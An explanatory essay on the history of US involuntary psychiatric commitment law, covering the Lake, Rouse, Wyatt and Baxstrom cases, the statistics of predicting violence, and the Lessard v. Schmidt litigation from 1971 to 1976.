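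The trial judge invited Lake to apply again if she could show that some other facility would take her. In *Lake v. Cameron* (1966), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington, ruled five to four that the government was responsible for this search. Chief Judge David Bazelon reasoned that a poor and confused woman could not find out what was available, while the government could. A 1964 statute let judges in the District order any "alternative course of treatment" in place of the hospital. Bazelon wrote that confinement for a patient's own protection should go no further than that protection requires. He listed alternatives for the trial judge to consider, including foster care, visiting nurses, day care and an identification card so that the police could take her home.

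A less restrictive alternative serves the same purpose as confinement while taking away less liberty. *Lake* required a search for such an alternative but did not require the government to create one.

Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, objected in dissent that judges should not be surveying the city's welfare services. He noted that Lake had asked for her release, and the majority had neither released her nor decided whether the hospital held her lawfully. He added that nobody would have complained about identical care in a place called "Columbia Rest Haven", although she would have been no freer there. His practical doubts gained some support in 1967, when the trial court found no suitable alternative and Lake stayed in the hospital. Even so, courts were increasingly accepting the majority's principle by 1976, according to Wexler.

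### Rouse v. Cameron: treatment as the price of confinement

Charles Rouse was also in St. Elizabeths. The police had caught him at night with a .45 pistol and some 600 rounds of ammunition. The offense carried at most a year in jail, but the court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to the hospital. By 1966 he had been there four years. When he complained that he was getting no treatment, the trial judge replied that this was not a question for a court.

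In the D.C. Circuit's *Rouse v. Cameron* (1966), Judge Bazelon held that a patient confined in a public mental hospital had a right to treatment. He relied on a 1964 statute that entitled such patients to psychiatric care, so he did not have to decide whether the Constitution required it. The hospital had to show that it was making a genuine effort to treat Rouse, but not that it could cure him. This meant examining him at the start and periodically afterward, and giving him a program suited to his needs. Doctors could not simply call life on the ward "environmental therapy" and assume that it helped.

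The hospital also could not use a lack of staff as an excuse. The federal Draft Act of 1952 had provided for treatment only "to the extent that facilities, equipment, and personnel are available". Congress left those words out of the District's statute, and Bazelon took the omission as deliberate. He also cited the American Psychiatric Association's opinion that no tax-supported hospital in the country had enough staff. By that reasoning, almost any patient in a public hospital might have grounds for a case.

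Judge Danaher pointed out in dissent that Rouse did not want treatment. Rouse had dropped out of group therapy, and his own expert testified that he was not mentally ill. He wanted to leave, and he invoked the right to treatment to seek his release. The decision helped him because it allowed a court to release a patient if the hospital had been given a chance to treat him and had not done so.

### Wyatt v. Stickney: minimum staffing

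*Lake* and *Rouse* each concerned one patient, but *Wyatt v. Stickney* reached a whole state system. It began as a dispute over jobs. In 1970 revenue fell from Alabama's cigarette tax, which helped to pay for mental health care, and Bryce Hospital in Tuscaloosa dismissed 99 employees. The state's mental health commissioner, Stonewall Stickney, later admitted that he had hoped the layoffs would cause a crisis the governor could not ignore, according to *Keys to the Asylum* (Waters, 1989). Some of the employees sued. Judge Frank Johnson, who had ruled for the civil rights movement in the Montgomery bus case, showed more interest in the patients than in the jobs, so the employees recast their suit. One of them had a fifteen-year-old nephew in Bryce named Ricky Wyatt. He had no mental illness, as Tucker (2022), one of the patients' lawyers, recounts in an article also called *Wyatt v. Stickney*.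 A juvenile court had sent him there to improve his behavior.

Bryce had about 5,000 patients and 1,600 employees. Three of its doctors had some psychiatric training, but none was a board-certified psychiatrist. Between 1,500 and 1,600 of the patients were old people who had no mental illness or could not benefit from psychiatric treatment, and about 1,000 more had intellectual disabilities. In *Wyatt v. Stickney* (1971), Judge Johnson of the U.S. District Court went further than Bazelon and found a right to treatment in the Constitution. He held that the state violated due process when it confined people on the theory that they needed therapy and then provided none. He gave the state six months to improve.

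The state did not improve enough. In April 1972 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama ordered it to meet 35 standards in a second *Wyatt v. Stickney* ruling (1972). Some were modest, such as a right to go outdoors and a limit of six people to a bedroom. Every patient had to have an individual treatment plan. The most expensive standard required a minimum staff of about 207 for every 250 patients, including two psychiatrists, twelve registered nurses, cooks and a messenger. Johnson warned that a shortage of money would not excuse a failure to meet the standards.

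At that ratio, 5,000 patients needed about 4,150 employees. The state could hire some 2,550 more people, or keep its existing staff and reduce the number of patients to about 1,930. Sending away the elderly patients and those with intellectual disabilities would have achieved about four-fifths of that reduction. The state could not have met the standard quickly with money alone, because 5,000 patients also required forty psychiatrists, and Bryce had one doctor with the training to qualify.

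Paul Davis, a reporter who covered the case, estimated that the staff required by the standards would cost $1 million a year for every 250 patients, or $4,000 a patient. Alabama was then spending a total of about $2,750 a year on each patient. Davis told Waters how the state expected to avoid bankruptcy: "we're going to send all the Aunt Bessies home." The standards based staffing on the number of patients in the hospital, so each discharge reduced what the state had to spend. Johnson also ordered "adequate transitional treatment and care" for people after release, but he set no staffing ratios for it and did not require a statewide system of community services.

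By Waters's figures, the number of patients in Alabama fell from 8,100 to 2,000 between 1971 and 1988, while the staff grew from 2,100 to 6,000 and annual spending rose from $26 million to $226 million. Alabama therefore both discharged patients and spent much more on those who stayed. The changes came slowly, and the state had still not met all of the standards when the parties settled in 1986.

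It is harder to say how much of the fall the case caused. By Tucker's counts, Alabama's two state hospitals for the mentally ill lost only about 15 percent of their patients between 1964 and 1970, while the national census fell about twice as fast. Alabama then caught up, but it had joined Medicaid only in 1970, so the federal incentive to use nursing homes arrived at the same time as the lawsuit. The ruling probably sped up a decline that would have happened anyway.

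Other states watched the case closely. Stanley Weinstein, then a mental health official in Maryland, recalled in a profile by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, that staffing became an issue for most states, and Maryland drew up its own standards. But not all judges accepted a constitutional right to treatment. In 1972, a federal court in Georgia refused to recognize one and added that courts could not enforce it in any case.

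The new bar had grown by the time of *Wyatt*. Birnbaum represented the patients, and Ennis, Charles Halpern and Paul Friedman appeared for outside organizations that supported them. Ennis, Halpern and Friedman also helped found the Mental Health Law Project in Washington the same year.

### California's statute

California had meanwhile changed its law without a court order. Legislative researchers reported in 1966 that commitment hearings lasted less than five minutes on average. The next year the legislature passed the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act, named after its sponsors, a Republican and two Democrats, and Governor Ronald Reagan signed it. Its first stated aim was to end "inappropriate, indefinite, and involuntary commitment".

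The Act replaced the single open-ended order with a series of short ones. Police officers and designated clinicians could send a person to a hospital for up to 72 hours of evaluation if mental illness made the person a danger to self or others, or gravely disabled, meaning unable to provide for food, clothing or shelter. The hospital could then certify another 14 days of treatment, which the patient could challenge before a judge. After that most patients had to leave, but the hospital could keep a suicidal patient for 14 more days. If a patient had threatened, attempted or inflicted physical harm, the state could ask a court to extend the stay, originally by up to 90 days.

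Gravely disabled patients went through a separate procedure. A court could appoint a conservator, a guardian who could consent to treatment and place the person in a locked facility. The appointment ended after a year unless someone proved the case again. California thus kept the *parens patriae* power but limited it to survival needs.

Under the Act, needing treatment was no longer enough to justify involuntary commitment. A man with florid delusions might have to be released if he could describe a workable plan for meals and a room. Such releases have been the main complaint of patients' families ever since, and researchers soon began counting arrests among former patients. Many other states nevertheless copied the Act's combination of dangerousness, grave disability and fixed time limits.

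### The Baxstrom and Dixon patients

Once danger became the main ground for commitment, it mattered greatly whether anyone could predict it. The best early evidence came from a court case that forced doctors to give up patients they considered dangerous.

Johnnie Baxstrom, convicted of assault in New York, became mentally ill in prison and went to Dannemora, a prison-system hospital. His sentence expired in December 1961, but Dannemora kept him because state psychiatrists said he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966) the Supreme Court held that New York had denied him equal protection by not giving him the jury trial and the judicial ruling on dangerousness that other people facing commitment could have. A jury freed him that May, and he died of epileptic seizures within weeks.

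The ruling applied to everyone in his position, and New York moved 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to 18 civil hospitals, whose staff dreaded their arrival. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza tracked what happened to them. Steadman reported in a 1973 talk, *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, that only 26 of the 967 had gone back to a secure hospital by 1970. About half had spent time out of the hospital.

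The researchers drew a sample of 246 for closer study. One in five had a record of assault over the four years, mostly in the hospital. Of the 121 who were released, 21 had been arrested and nine convicted after an average of about two and a half years in the community. The convictions included three felonies, for grand larceny, weapon possession and robbery.

In *Dixon v. Attorney General* (1971), a federal court ordered new commitment procedures for patients at Farview, a maximum-security hospital in Pennsylvania, and 586 of them moved out. Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby found in *The Criminally Insane* (1979) that about 14 percent of those who returned to the community injured someone or tried to within four years.

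These cases come close to a natural experiment because judges, not doctors, decided who would leave the secure hospitals. Normally nobody can test a prediction of violence, because the person it concerns stays locked up. However, the judges' decisions covered only the transfer to civil hospitals, where doctors still chose whom to discharge. About half of the Baxstrom patients were still in a hospital in 1970 and had little chance to commit crimes outside it. Steadman found that patients with a record of assault were released almost as often as the rest, so the doctors do not seem to have discharged only the least violent patients.

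The obvious objection is that the Baxstrom patients may have been dangerous when they entered secure hospitals and grown out of it there. They averaged 47 years old and had spent an average of 14 years in those hospitals, and violence falls steeply with age. The 26 who went back to secure hospitals averaged 33. Steadman accepted the point and warned that his patients did not represent new arrivals, who averaged 30 in a group he was then studying.

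The sample also overrepresented women. It included all 47 women but only a fifth of the men, so women made up 19 percent of the sample but only 5 percent of the whole group. Steadman appears not to have weighted his percentages, so if the women offended less, as women generally do, his figures understate the trouble the men caused. Police and hospital records also miss many assaults.

The doctors' judgments still had some value. Steadman compared the Baxstrom patients, whom the doctors had held back, with 359 others whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling. Only 6 percent of the approved patients had a recorded assault, compared with 20 percent of the Baxstrom patients. The approved patients were about ten years older, which may account for much of the difference. Even so, the doctors had correctly judged which group was more dangerous, though they were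 wrong to treat nearly everyone in that group as dangerous.

Younger and more recently violent patients did worse. *Court-mandated community outpatient treatment for persons found not guilty* followed 79 people whom courts had acquitted as insane and sent to compulsory outpatient care. Within five years police had rearrested 25 of them, 18 for violent crimes. Supervision seems to matter too. *Recent Political and Research Appraisals of the Psychiatric Security Review Board Model* reports on men with schizophrenia whom an Oregon board supervised and then discharged in the early 1980s. Of these men, 15 percent were charged with a crime, violent or not, while under the board's supervision, and 53 percent were after final discharge.

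### Why most people flagged as dangerous are not

Even a good test for something rare makes many mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 people will be violent, a test that correctly identifies 80 percent of the violent and 80 percent of the harmless will label 230 people violent, of whom 190 are harmless.

| | Will be violent | Will not be violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags as dangerous | 40 | 190 | 230 |
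| Test clears | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The test catches 40 of the 50. It also flags a fifth of the 950 harmless people, which is 190. A state that committed everyone the test flagged would confine 230 people, and 190 of them, or 83 percent, would have hurt nobody. That percentage is high mainly because the base rate, the share of the group who will be violent, is low. If 200 of the 1,000 were going to be violent, as in the Baxstrom sample, the same test would flag 160 of them and 160 harmless people.

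Steadman's own attempt at a test had this problem. He scored each man from 0 to 15 on his criminal record. The 26 men who went back to secure hospitals averaged 9.2, compared with 6.0 for the whole group, but more than 90 percent of those who scored 9 or higher never went back. Steadman (1973) also reported that no combination of factors reliably separated the 26 from the others.

Whether this many mistakes is acceptable depends partly on how long people are held. Holding 190 harmless people for three days to prevent 40 assaults may be defensible, while holding them for fourteen years is not, and California's short time limits made each mistake less harmful. But the people who decide whether to hold someone are more troubled by a mistaken release than by a mistaken detention. The trial judge in *Rouse* said he would think himself derelict if he released Rouse and Rouse then shot somebody.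 No judge faces comparable blame for keeping a harmless man on the ward, because nobody ever learns that he was harmless.

Prediction of violence has improved since 1972, but it remains limited. Clinicians now score standard lists of risk factors instead of relying on impressions. In the *BMJ* in 2012, Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled studies of almost 25,000 people and found that 41 percent of those rated a violence risk by such tools went on to be violent, while 91 percent of those rated low-risk did not. Many of these people had already committed crimes, so violence was common in the group to begin with. In 2017 Fazel's group tested a newer tool on psychiatric patients in Sweden, of whom only about 1 percent committed a violent crime within a year. It ranked patients well by risk, but only about one in nine of those above its 5 percent risk threshold offended. In Medical Xpress (2018),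 the forensic psychologist Michael Vitacco said that the HCR-20, the tool hospitals use most in deciding on release, was poor at predicting who would end up back in custody.

A court that distrusts forecasts can instead ask what the person has already done, as the court did in *Lessard* by requiring a recent overt act. This rule works partly by raising the base rate. If 250 of every 1,000 people who recently attacked or threatened someone will be violent again, the test in the example flags 200 of them and 150 harmless people, so most of those it flags are dangerous. But the state must wait for the first attack or threat, even when the person's family expected it.

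## Lessard v. Schmidt, 1971 to 1976

On October 29, 1971, two police officers picked up Alberta Lessard in front of her home in West Allis, a suburb of Milwaukee. They believed she had attempted suicide, so they took her to the county's Mental Health Center and filled out a form for emergency detention. Harris, in *Defining What It Means to Care* (2023), gives Lessard's side. Lessard, a former schoolteacher, thought someone was at her door, lowered herself from a second-story window and landed unhurt. A person who saw her called the police, and the officers did not believe her when she said she had not been trying to die. Harris, whose own mother spent decades as a patient in Milwaukee's public system, is sympathetic to Lessard, but no eyewitness ever contradicted this version in court.

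### Twenty-six days

Most of what followed happened without Lessard's knowledge. Sprecher's opinion gives the dates. On November 1 the officers repeated their allegations to a county judge, Christ Seraphim, who approved ten more days of detention. On November 4 the center's director, Dr. George Currier, reported that she had schizophrenia and recommended permanent commitment. Seraphim named two doctors to examine her and extended the detention again. He interviewed her at the hospital the next day without telling her beforehand that he was coming.

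On November 9 or 10 Lessard contacted Milwaukee Legal Services, a federally funded legal aid office, on her own, and Robert Blondis and Thomas Dixon took her case. At 2 p.m. on November 15 she learned that her commitment hearing would begin at 8:30 the next morning. The notice gave only the date, time and place. Judge Seraphim postponed the hearing to November 24 so that her lawyer could attend, but refused to let her wait at home. Sprecher counts 16 days before she had any hearing (his own dates give 18) and 26 days before she had a full one.

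Three doctors and one of the officers testified on November 24. All the evidence that Lessard had attempted suicide was hearsay, meaning the witnesses were repeating what others had told them. Dr. Kennedy, a psychiatrist at the hospital, testified that she had no suicidal tendencies that day and that he knew of no plan to harm anyone else. Lessard offered to see a doctor as an outpatient if she could go home. The judge committed her for thirty days, and the only reason he gave was that she was "mentally ill".

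He thought he needed only probable cause to believe that she was ill. The transcript suggests that he was also influenced by her supposed conviction for making telephone calls to Marquette University. The only other evidence was her belief that Communists had infiltrated the National Education Association, the teachers' organization. Sprecher remarked that many people held that belief and nobody had accused them of insanity.

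The hospital sent her home three days later on "parole", a conditional release. But the judge's order stayed in force, and the authorities renewed it every month for almost a year. During that time the law presumed her incompetent, and the hospital could take her back without a new hearing if it thought she was not safe to be at large.

Wisconsin's statute allowed far longer detentions than Lessard's. The police could hold a person who seemed violent and irresponsible for 5 days. A court could add 10 days if safety seemed to require it, and then 30 more, which it could extend to 90. A person could therefore be held for up to 105 days without a hearing. A patient who asked for a jury could wait another 40 days, for a total of 145.

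Lessard's lawyers sued in federal court on November 12, while she was still in the hospital, on behalf of every adult Wisconsin was holding under the statute. Because they wanted an injunction against a state law, federal law then required a panel of three judges, with any appeal going directly to the Supreme Court. Sprecher, from the federal appeals court in Chicago, sat with two district judges from Wisconsin. They decided the case on October 18, 1972.

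| | Wisconsin law in 1971 | What the panel required |
|---|---|---|
| First hearing | None for up to 145 days | Within 48 hours, on probable cause |
| Full hearing | No early deadline | Within 10 to 14 days |
| Notice | A court could omit it | The grounds, the witnesses and the patient's rights |
| Lawyer | A guardian, if the judge chose to name one | A lawyer arguing the patient's side, free if necessary |
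| Psychiatric interview | No warning | A warning that the patient may stay silent |
| Hearsay | Courts admitted it | Excluded, as in other trials |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Ground | Mentally ill and a "proper subject for custody and treatment" | Mentally ill and dangerous, with a recent overt act |
| Alternatives | No duty to look for any | Proof that none would do |

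### Why a civil case needed criminal safeguards

Sprecher began by observing that if a sociologist rated a man 80 percent likely to commit a felony, no law would let the state lock him up, but a psychiatrist who made the same forecast could usually get him committed. The two arguments for this difference were that patients received treatment in exchange for their liberty and that commitment was a civil matter, not a criminal one.

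He answered the first argument by pointing out that hospitals often provided little treatment, that many illnesses did not respond to it, and that long confinement could make patients sicker. He added that the state had to commit a person lawfully before it could treat him by force. This last point holds regardless of the medical ones, for which he had little evidence, chiefly a law review article and testimony at Senate hearings. Hospitals had been using antipsychotic drugs for eighteen years by then, but the opinion mostly discusses drugs as something that can make a patient look mentally ill to a judge.

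The Treatment Advocacy Center, a Virginia group that campaigns for easier commitment, complains in its summary of the case that the judges assumed mentally ill people were free. A patient may already have lost much of his liberty to psychosis, and treatment may restore it. This criticism is fair, but it bears more on who should be committed than on whether the patient should have a lawyer.

Sprecher answered the second argument with two Supreme Court decisions about children. *In re Gault* had already given children facing a reformatory the right to counsel in a civil proceeding. *In re Winship* (1970) then required proof beyond a reasonable doubt in such cases, because the child could lose his liberty and would carry a stigma. The Court required this even though juvenile proceedings were confidential and a finding of delinquency took away no civil rights. A committed adult in Wisconsin lost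 both liberty and civil rights, and had no confidentiality. Sprecher reasoned that the adult therefore had a stronger claim to the higher standard than the child did.

The comparison with juvenile court works well for lawyers, notice and prompt hearings, which help any court get its facts right. It works less well for the standard of proof, because a juvenile court decides whether a boy stole a car, which a witness may know, while a commitment court has to predict what a person will do. Mistaken releases also have different consequences, since a guilty boy escapes a penalty but a very sick woman may stay sick.

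Sprecher also wrote that patients stood to lose civil rights and would have difficulty finding work or renting a house afterward. He quoted testimony from Bruce Ennis, who was then campaigning against commitment, that employers preferred former felons to former patients. The loss of rights was real, but it is an odd reason for making commitment harder, since the legislature could have repealed the legal disabilities and left the hospitals alone. Some of these disabilities did not even depend on commitment, since Wisconsin presumed voluntary patients incompetent as well.

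The most alarming evidence was the death rate among resident mental patients, which was 91.8 per 1,000 each year, compared with 9.5 among Americans in general. In Wisconsin the rates were 85.1 and 9.7. Sprecher conceded that age explained part of the gap and suggested that a shortage of doctors explained some of the rest. Wisconsin had one physician for every 175 patients and ranked 46th of the 50 states.

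Age explains only part of the hospitals' death rate. About 30 percent of state hospital patients in the 1960s were 65 or older, and roughly 60 of every 1,000 Americans of that age died each year. If younger patients died at a rate of 5 per 1,000, age alone would account for roughly 22 deaths per 1,000 patients, more than double the national rate but only a quarter of the hospitals' actual rate. Much of the remainder could still have been due to the condition of the people admitted, many of whom were already senile and failing. The figures cannot separate those deaths from deaths that the hospitals caused. Wisconsin's staffing was also closer to the standard than its rank implies, because the American Psychiatric Association recommended one physician per 150 patients on long-stay wards, though one per 30 for new admissions.

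Sprecher added that mental institutions held 679,000 people in 1963 and state and federal prisons only 250,000. The first number is well above the state hospital census of the time, so it must include other institutions, and the second leaves out county jails. Even with those adjustments, far more Americans were in mental institutions than in prison. Wisconsin sent people to state hospitals at the fifth-highest rate in the country.

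### Two hearings and a proper notice

The Supreme Court had held in *Boddie v. Connecticut* (1971) that the government must offer a hearing before it takes away any significant property interest. Sprecher reasoned that liberty deserves at least as much protection. He made an exception for emergencies, when the state could seize a person who threatened violence to himself or others, but could hold him only until it could bring him before a neutral judge, and for no more than 48 hours. At that hearing the state had to show probable cause. The patient had to be present, with a lawyer, and not so heavily medicated that he could not take part.

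Doctors had long objected that hearings upset sick people. Sprecher replied that nobody had yet established that the person was sick. He cited the case of a sixteen-year-old girl who spent a night in a Milwaukee hospital under the emergency law because she wanted to leave Marquette University and the authorities had not reached her parents.

He did not explain why he chose 48 hours, and the panel later softened the limit by excluding Saturdays, Sundays and holidays in its 1974 *Order of Judgment*. A person whom the police detained at six on a Friday evening could therefore wait until six on Tuesday evening for a hearing, or until Wednesday if Monday was a holiday. The wait until Wednesday was five days, the same as the old limit on emergency detention, but a judge now had to hear the patient at the end of it.

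The full hearing had to follow within ten to fourteen days. Sprecher saw no reason why psychiatrists should need longer, particularly when their examinations lasted ten or fifteen minutes, as Lessard's had. A Minnesota official had told the Senate that a murderer pleading insanity could count on a thorough examination, while an ordinary citizen facing commitment would be lucky to get fifteen minutes with two general practitioners. Sprecher wrote that if a hospital had too few staff to examine someone in two weeks, it was hard to see how keeping him there helped him.

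Before the full hearing, the patient had to receive notice of the reasons for his detention, the legal standard, the names of the witnesses, the gist of their testimony and his right to a jury. The right to a jury mattered in Wisconsin, where a legislative committee had tried to abolish commitment juries in 1947 because they too often refused to commit people doctors wanted committed.

### The guardian and the lawyer

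Wisconsin argued that Lessard already had legal help because Judge Seraphim had appointed an attorney, Daniel Noonan, as her guardian ad litem. But a guardian ad litem looks after a person's interests in a case as he judges them, whereas a lawyer argues for what the client wants. When Lessard protested at spending another ten days in the hospital before her hearing, Noonan told her that she was "stuck with it" and did not ask the judge to release her or choose an earlier date.

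Two studies gave Sprecher better evidence than the conduct of one unhelpful guardian. A 1967 study of Wisconsin by the law professor George Dix had found that nearly all guardians saw their role as Noonan did. A study of 55 New York cases by a researcher named Gupta had found that 12 patients got out in the 18 cases where the lawyer sought the patient's release. In the other 37 cases, only one patient got out, an elderly patient whom a psychiatrist discharged.

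The contrast is striking but probably exaggerates what lawyers can achieve. A lawyer is more likely to press for release when the patient is fairly well and the case for commitment is weak, and such patients would have done better anyway. Gupta acknowledged that the results could have other causes. Still, a hearing does little to test the state's case if nobody argues for release.

The panel held that every patient had a right to a lawyer of this kind before the first hearing, at public expense if necessary. It did not require that the lawyer be present at the psychiatric interview, where he might keep the patient from talking, and suggested that recordings might be enough. It also left open whether patients could choose an independent psychiatrist, because Lessard's lawyers had turned down the offer of one. The lawyers won nearly everything else they had asked for.

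### Hearsay and the right to silence

The state hardly defended the use of hearsay. Sprecher saw no reason why secondhand evidence would be more reliable in a commitment hearing than in other trials, and Lessard's case supported his view, since the entire story of her suicide attempt was secondhand. But he did not discuss the burden that excluding hearsay puts on families. Relatives are usually the ones who have seen a patient at his worst, so without hearsay a mother may have to testify against her son in open court and then take him home if she loses.

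The panel had more trouble with the right to silence. The Fifth Amendment protects a person from having to be a witness against himself in a criminal case, and *Gault* had extended that protection to children who might lose their liberty. In a commitment case, the patient's own words to the psychiatrist are often the main evidence. Yet Sprecher admitted that it would be "ludicrous" if a seriously ill person went without available treatment because a lawyer had advised him to say nothing. He required the psychiatrist and the patient's lawyer to tell the patient that his statements might lead to commitment and that he need not speak. If the patient then chose to talk, the state could use what he said. Sprecher expected most patients to talk, as Lessard had.

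A footnote considerably weakens the protection for patients who hear the warning but are too ill to understand it. Sprecher wrote that courts should presume such a patient competent, and that if his statements later showed him to be mentally ill, using them would not violate his rights, because the state would still have to prove that he was dangerous.

Sprecher also claimed that patients respond better to treatment when people deal with them fairly, which is plausible. For support, he cited Ennis, Thomas Szasz and Dr. Kennedy's remark that Lessard had improved during a period that included her dealings with lawyers and judges. She had also been in a hospital during that period, and Harris reports that the staff gave her drugs by force.

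### Proof, danger and the overt act

Wisconsin courts had allowed commitment on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the case for it only had to be more likely right than wrong. The Supreme Court had already ruled that this was too little proof to deport someone. Sprecher argued that commitment was worse than deportation, because a deported man can still marry, hold a job and live with his family.

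A standard of proof is in effect a judgment about which mistake is worse. A court that commits anyone more than 50 percent likely to be dangerous treats a needless commitment and a harmful release as equally bad. If it requires 90 percent, it treats a needless commitment as nine times as bad, because at that threshold a 10 percent chance of a needless commitment balances a 90 percent chance of a harmful release. Courts do not put a number on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but most lawyers would place it at 90 percent or higher.

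No forecast of violence comes close to that, so a literal reading would have ended commitment for dangerousness altogether. Judge Simon Sobeloff, whom Sprecher cited, had suggested that the state prove the underlying incidents beyond a reasonable doubt but the danger itself by "clear and convincing" evidence, an intermediate standard. The 1972 opinion is ambiguous on this point, since it requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of "all facts necessary" to show illness and danger. The *Order of Judgment* (1974) applied the criminal standard to "imminent dangerousness" as well. The Supreme Court later declined to require that standard in *Addington v. Texas* (1979).

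The panel interpreted Wisconsin's ground for commitment rather than finding it unconstitutional, building on a remark that the Supreme Court had made earlier that year in *Humphrey v. Cady*. The Court had read Wisconsin's definition of mental illness to cover only people whose potential for harm was great enough to justify "such a massive curtailment of liberty". Sprecher concluded that the state had to prove an "extreme likelihood" of immediate harm, and that the proof had to rest on a recent act, attempt or threat of substantial harm to the patient or someone else. The requirement of a recent overt act made the standard usable in practice, because a witness can testify to a threat and be cross-examined about it, while a diagnosis is much harder to test that way.

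Sprecher gave two reasons for requiring a finding of danger. The first was that psychiatric labels were defined so loosely that they could apply to almost anyone. The second, like Kittrie's argument about cancer patients, was that people with mental illness should be as free to refuse hospitalization as people with physical illness, "unless the state can prove" that their illness prevents them from making that decision.

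That exception is the weakest part of the opinion. It describes exactly the people whom *parens patriae* was supposed to help, but the test that follows does not provide for them. A woman who has stopped eating because she thinks her food is poisoned, for example, has threatened nobody. A judge could perhaps call her refusal an act of substantial harm to herself, but the opinion gives little guidance on this. California already covered such cases under its category of grave disability. Sprecher cited the California statute in a footnote on suicide but did not adopt that category.

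The footnote made the rule for self-harm even stricter. Even an actual suicide attempt could not justify commitment unless, at the time of the hearing, the person was in immediate danger of making another. Under that rule, Dr. Kennedy's testimony would have freed Lessard even if the police had been right about the window. Sprecher reasoned that suicide need not be irrational, since the law accepts that people can rationally decide to kill others. His argument proves that some suicidal people are rational, but it does not help a judge tell whether a particular person is.

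Critics objected quickly. One Milwaukee judge, quoted by the Treatment Advocacy Center, said that abandoning *parens patriae* would have "preposterous and barbarous results" and that he did not intend to do it. Darold Treffert, a Wisconsin psychiatrist, attacked the requirement of immediate harm in *Dying with Their Rights On* (1974), whose title became the critics' slogan. The two patients he names there, Angela and Rene, lived in Michigan, which had its own law, so their deaths cannot be blamed on the Milwaukee panel. But his argument was about the standard, which other states were adopting, and he was right that it left a gap.

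### The search for alternatives

Under the ruling, even a dangerous patient could be hospitalized only as a last resort. Sprecher took this principle from Supreme Court cases requiring governments to choose the means that intruded least on personal freedom, and from *Lake v. Cameron*, which had made the government responsible for looking for a less restrictive alternative. Anyone who recommended full-time hospitalization had to prove which alternatives existed, which ones he had investigated, and why those were unsuitable. The alternatives included outpatient treatment, day or night hospital care, a nursing home, visiting health aides, and care by a friend or relative.

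Judge Seraphim had considered none of these, although Lessard had proposed one herself. The rule would have worked as intended in her case, because she had a home and was willing to see a doctor.

It offers less to a patient who has neither. The 1974 order let the state commit someone when the alternatives were "unsuitable or unavailable", so a county with no clinic could still use the hospital and had no legal duty to open a clinic. The order also required proof beyond a reasonable doubt that someone had investigated every alternative. That is a heavy burden for a relative or general practitioner, and it is unclear what would satisfy it.

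### Ninety days and no money

The panel declared Lessard's commitment invalid and barred the authorities from renewing it. It gave Wisconsin 90 days to bring its procedures into line with the ruling and review every other patient's case. The state could let each patient switch to voluntary status, release him, or seek a new commitment under the new rules, with a lawyer and a hearing. Officials then had to report to the court on what they had done.

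Sprecher wrote that Wisconsin "should aid" departing patients' return to society, with help from state social agencies and perhaps daytime release or halfway houses. He ordered no spending on any of this, and the 1974 order, though much longer, included no money for care either. The Milwaukee panel prescribed hearings, whereas six months before its decision Judge Johnson had prescribed the number of nurses and cooks that Alabama's hospitals must have.

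The court did not rule on the right to treatment because Lessard's lawyers had challenged the way the state committed people, not the care it gave them. Sprecher noted that the issue was not before the court, and a judge would have had a weak legal basis for raising it unasked. But the omission affected what officials were likely to do. New hearings required lawyers, witnesses and psychiatrists' time, while discharging a patient required none of these. The order therefore made it more expensive to keep people in hospital without requiring the state to do any more for them after they left.

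Converting patients to voluntary status was another easy way to comply, but it was open to abuse because a signed form could replace the hearing. To prevent this, the 1974 order gave patients the right to see a lawyer before anyone asked them to sign. It also let them refuse medication that would leave them unable to prepare for a hearing, and required at least 96 hours' notice of the final hearing.

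### Twice to the Supreme Court and back

In their opinion, the judges explained their reasoning at length but gave few instructions. About six months after it appeared, Lessard's lawyers complained to the panel that officials had failed to comply in many instances. In July 1973 the two sides jointly asked the judges to explain what they had ordered. The judges instead entered a one-sentence judgment that only referred back to the opinion, and the state appealed.

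On January 14, 1974, the U.S. Supreme Court set the judgment aside in *Schmidt v. Lessard* without considering whether it was right. The Court found the injunction too vague. Federal Rule 65(d) requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, and not by reference to another document, but the panel had told officials only to stop enforcing "the present Wisconsin scheme". Officials need to know what an injunction forbids because they can be punished for contempt if they disobey it, and an appeals court needs to know what it is reviewing. Justice Douglas dissented without giving reasons.

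The panel then heard argument in May and issued the itemized order, which kept almost everything in the 1972 opinion. It replaced the "extreme likelihood" of harm with "imminent" danger. The order on hearings applied to Judge Seraphim, his successors and those working with him, because he was the only judge Lessard had sued. Judges elsewhere in Wisconsin had a declaration that the statute was unconstitutional, but no injunction named them.

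The state appealed again, and in 1975 the Supreme Court sent the case back a second time, again for a reason unrelated to mental illness. In *Younger v. Harris* (1971), the Court had told federal judges to stay out of pending state criminal prosecutions in nearly all circumstances. Sprecher had addressed *Younger* in 1972, mainly by observing that commitment was civil. Then in *Huffman v. Pursue* (1975), a case about an Ohio nuisance law, Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion extended the same restraint to some civil cases. He added that a person who loses in a state trial court must normally use the state's appeals before turning to a federal judge, even if the appeals look hopeless. The justices returned several cases for reconsideration in light of *Huffman*, including *Sendak v. Nihiser* (1975) and Lessard's.

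*Huffman* ruled out Sprecher's easiest answer but not his others. When Lessard sued on November 12, 1971, she had received no written notice of any state proceeding in which she could have raised her claims. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had held in the 1940s that a commitment was not an ordinary court action and that the patient could not appeal it. The legislature had since amended the statute without clearly creating an appeal, so Lessard could hardly be faulted for not pursuing one.

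On May 28, 1976, Sprecher and his two colleagues reinstated their judgment, four and a half years after police detained Alberta Lessard in West Allis. The Supreme Court had considered the case twice without deciding whether the Constitution required what the panel had ordered. *Lessard* therefore remained the decision of a single trial court, which judges in other states could follow or ignore.

### Alberta Lessard afterward

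Lessard lived for decades under the law she had changed. Meg Kissinger, a reporter for the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel, spent many hours at her house while working on an article about why the law makes it hard to get care for people with mental illness, an assignment prompted by the shooting of Representative Gabrielle Giffords. In a 2012 interview with Nieman Storyboard, Kissinger described Lessard as 91 years old and no danger to anybody. The police were still arresting her and taking her to the county's mental health complex.

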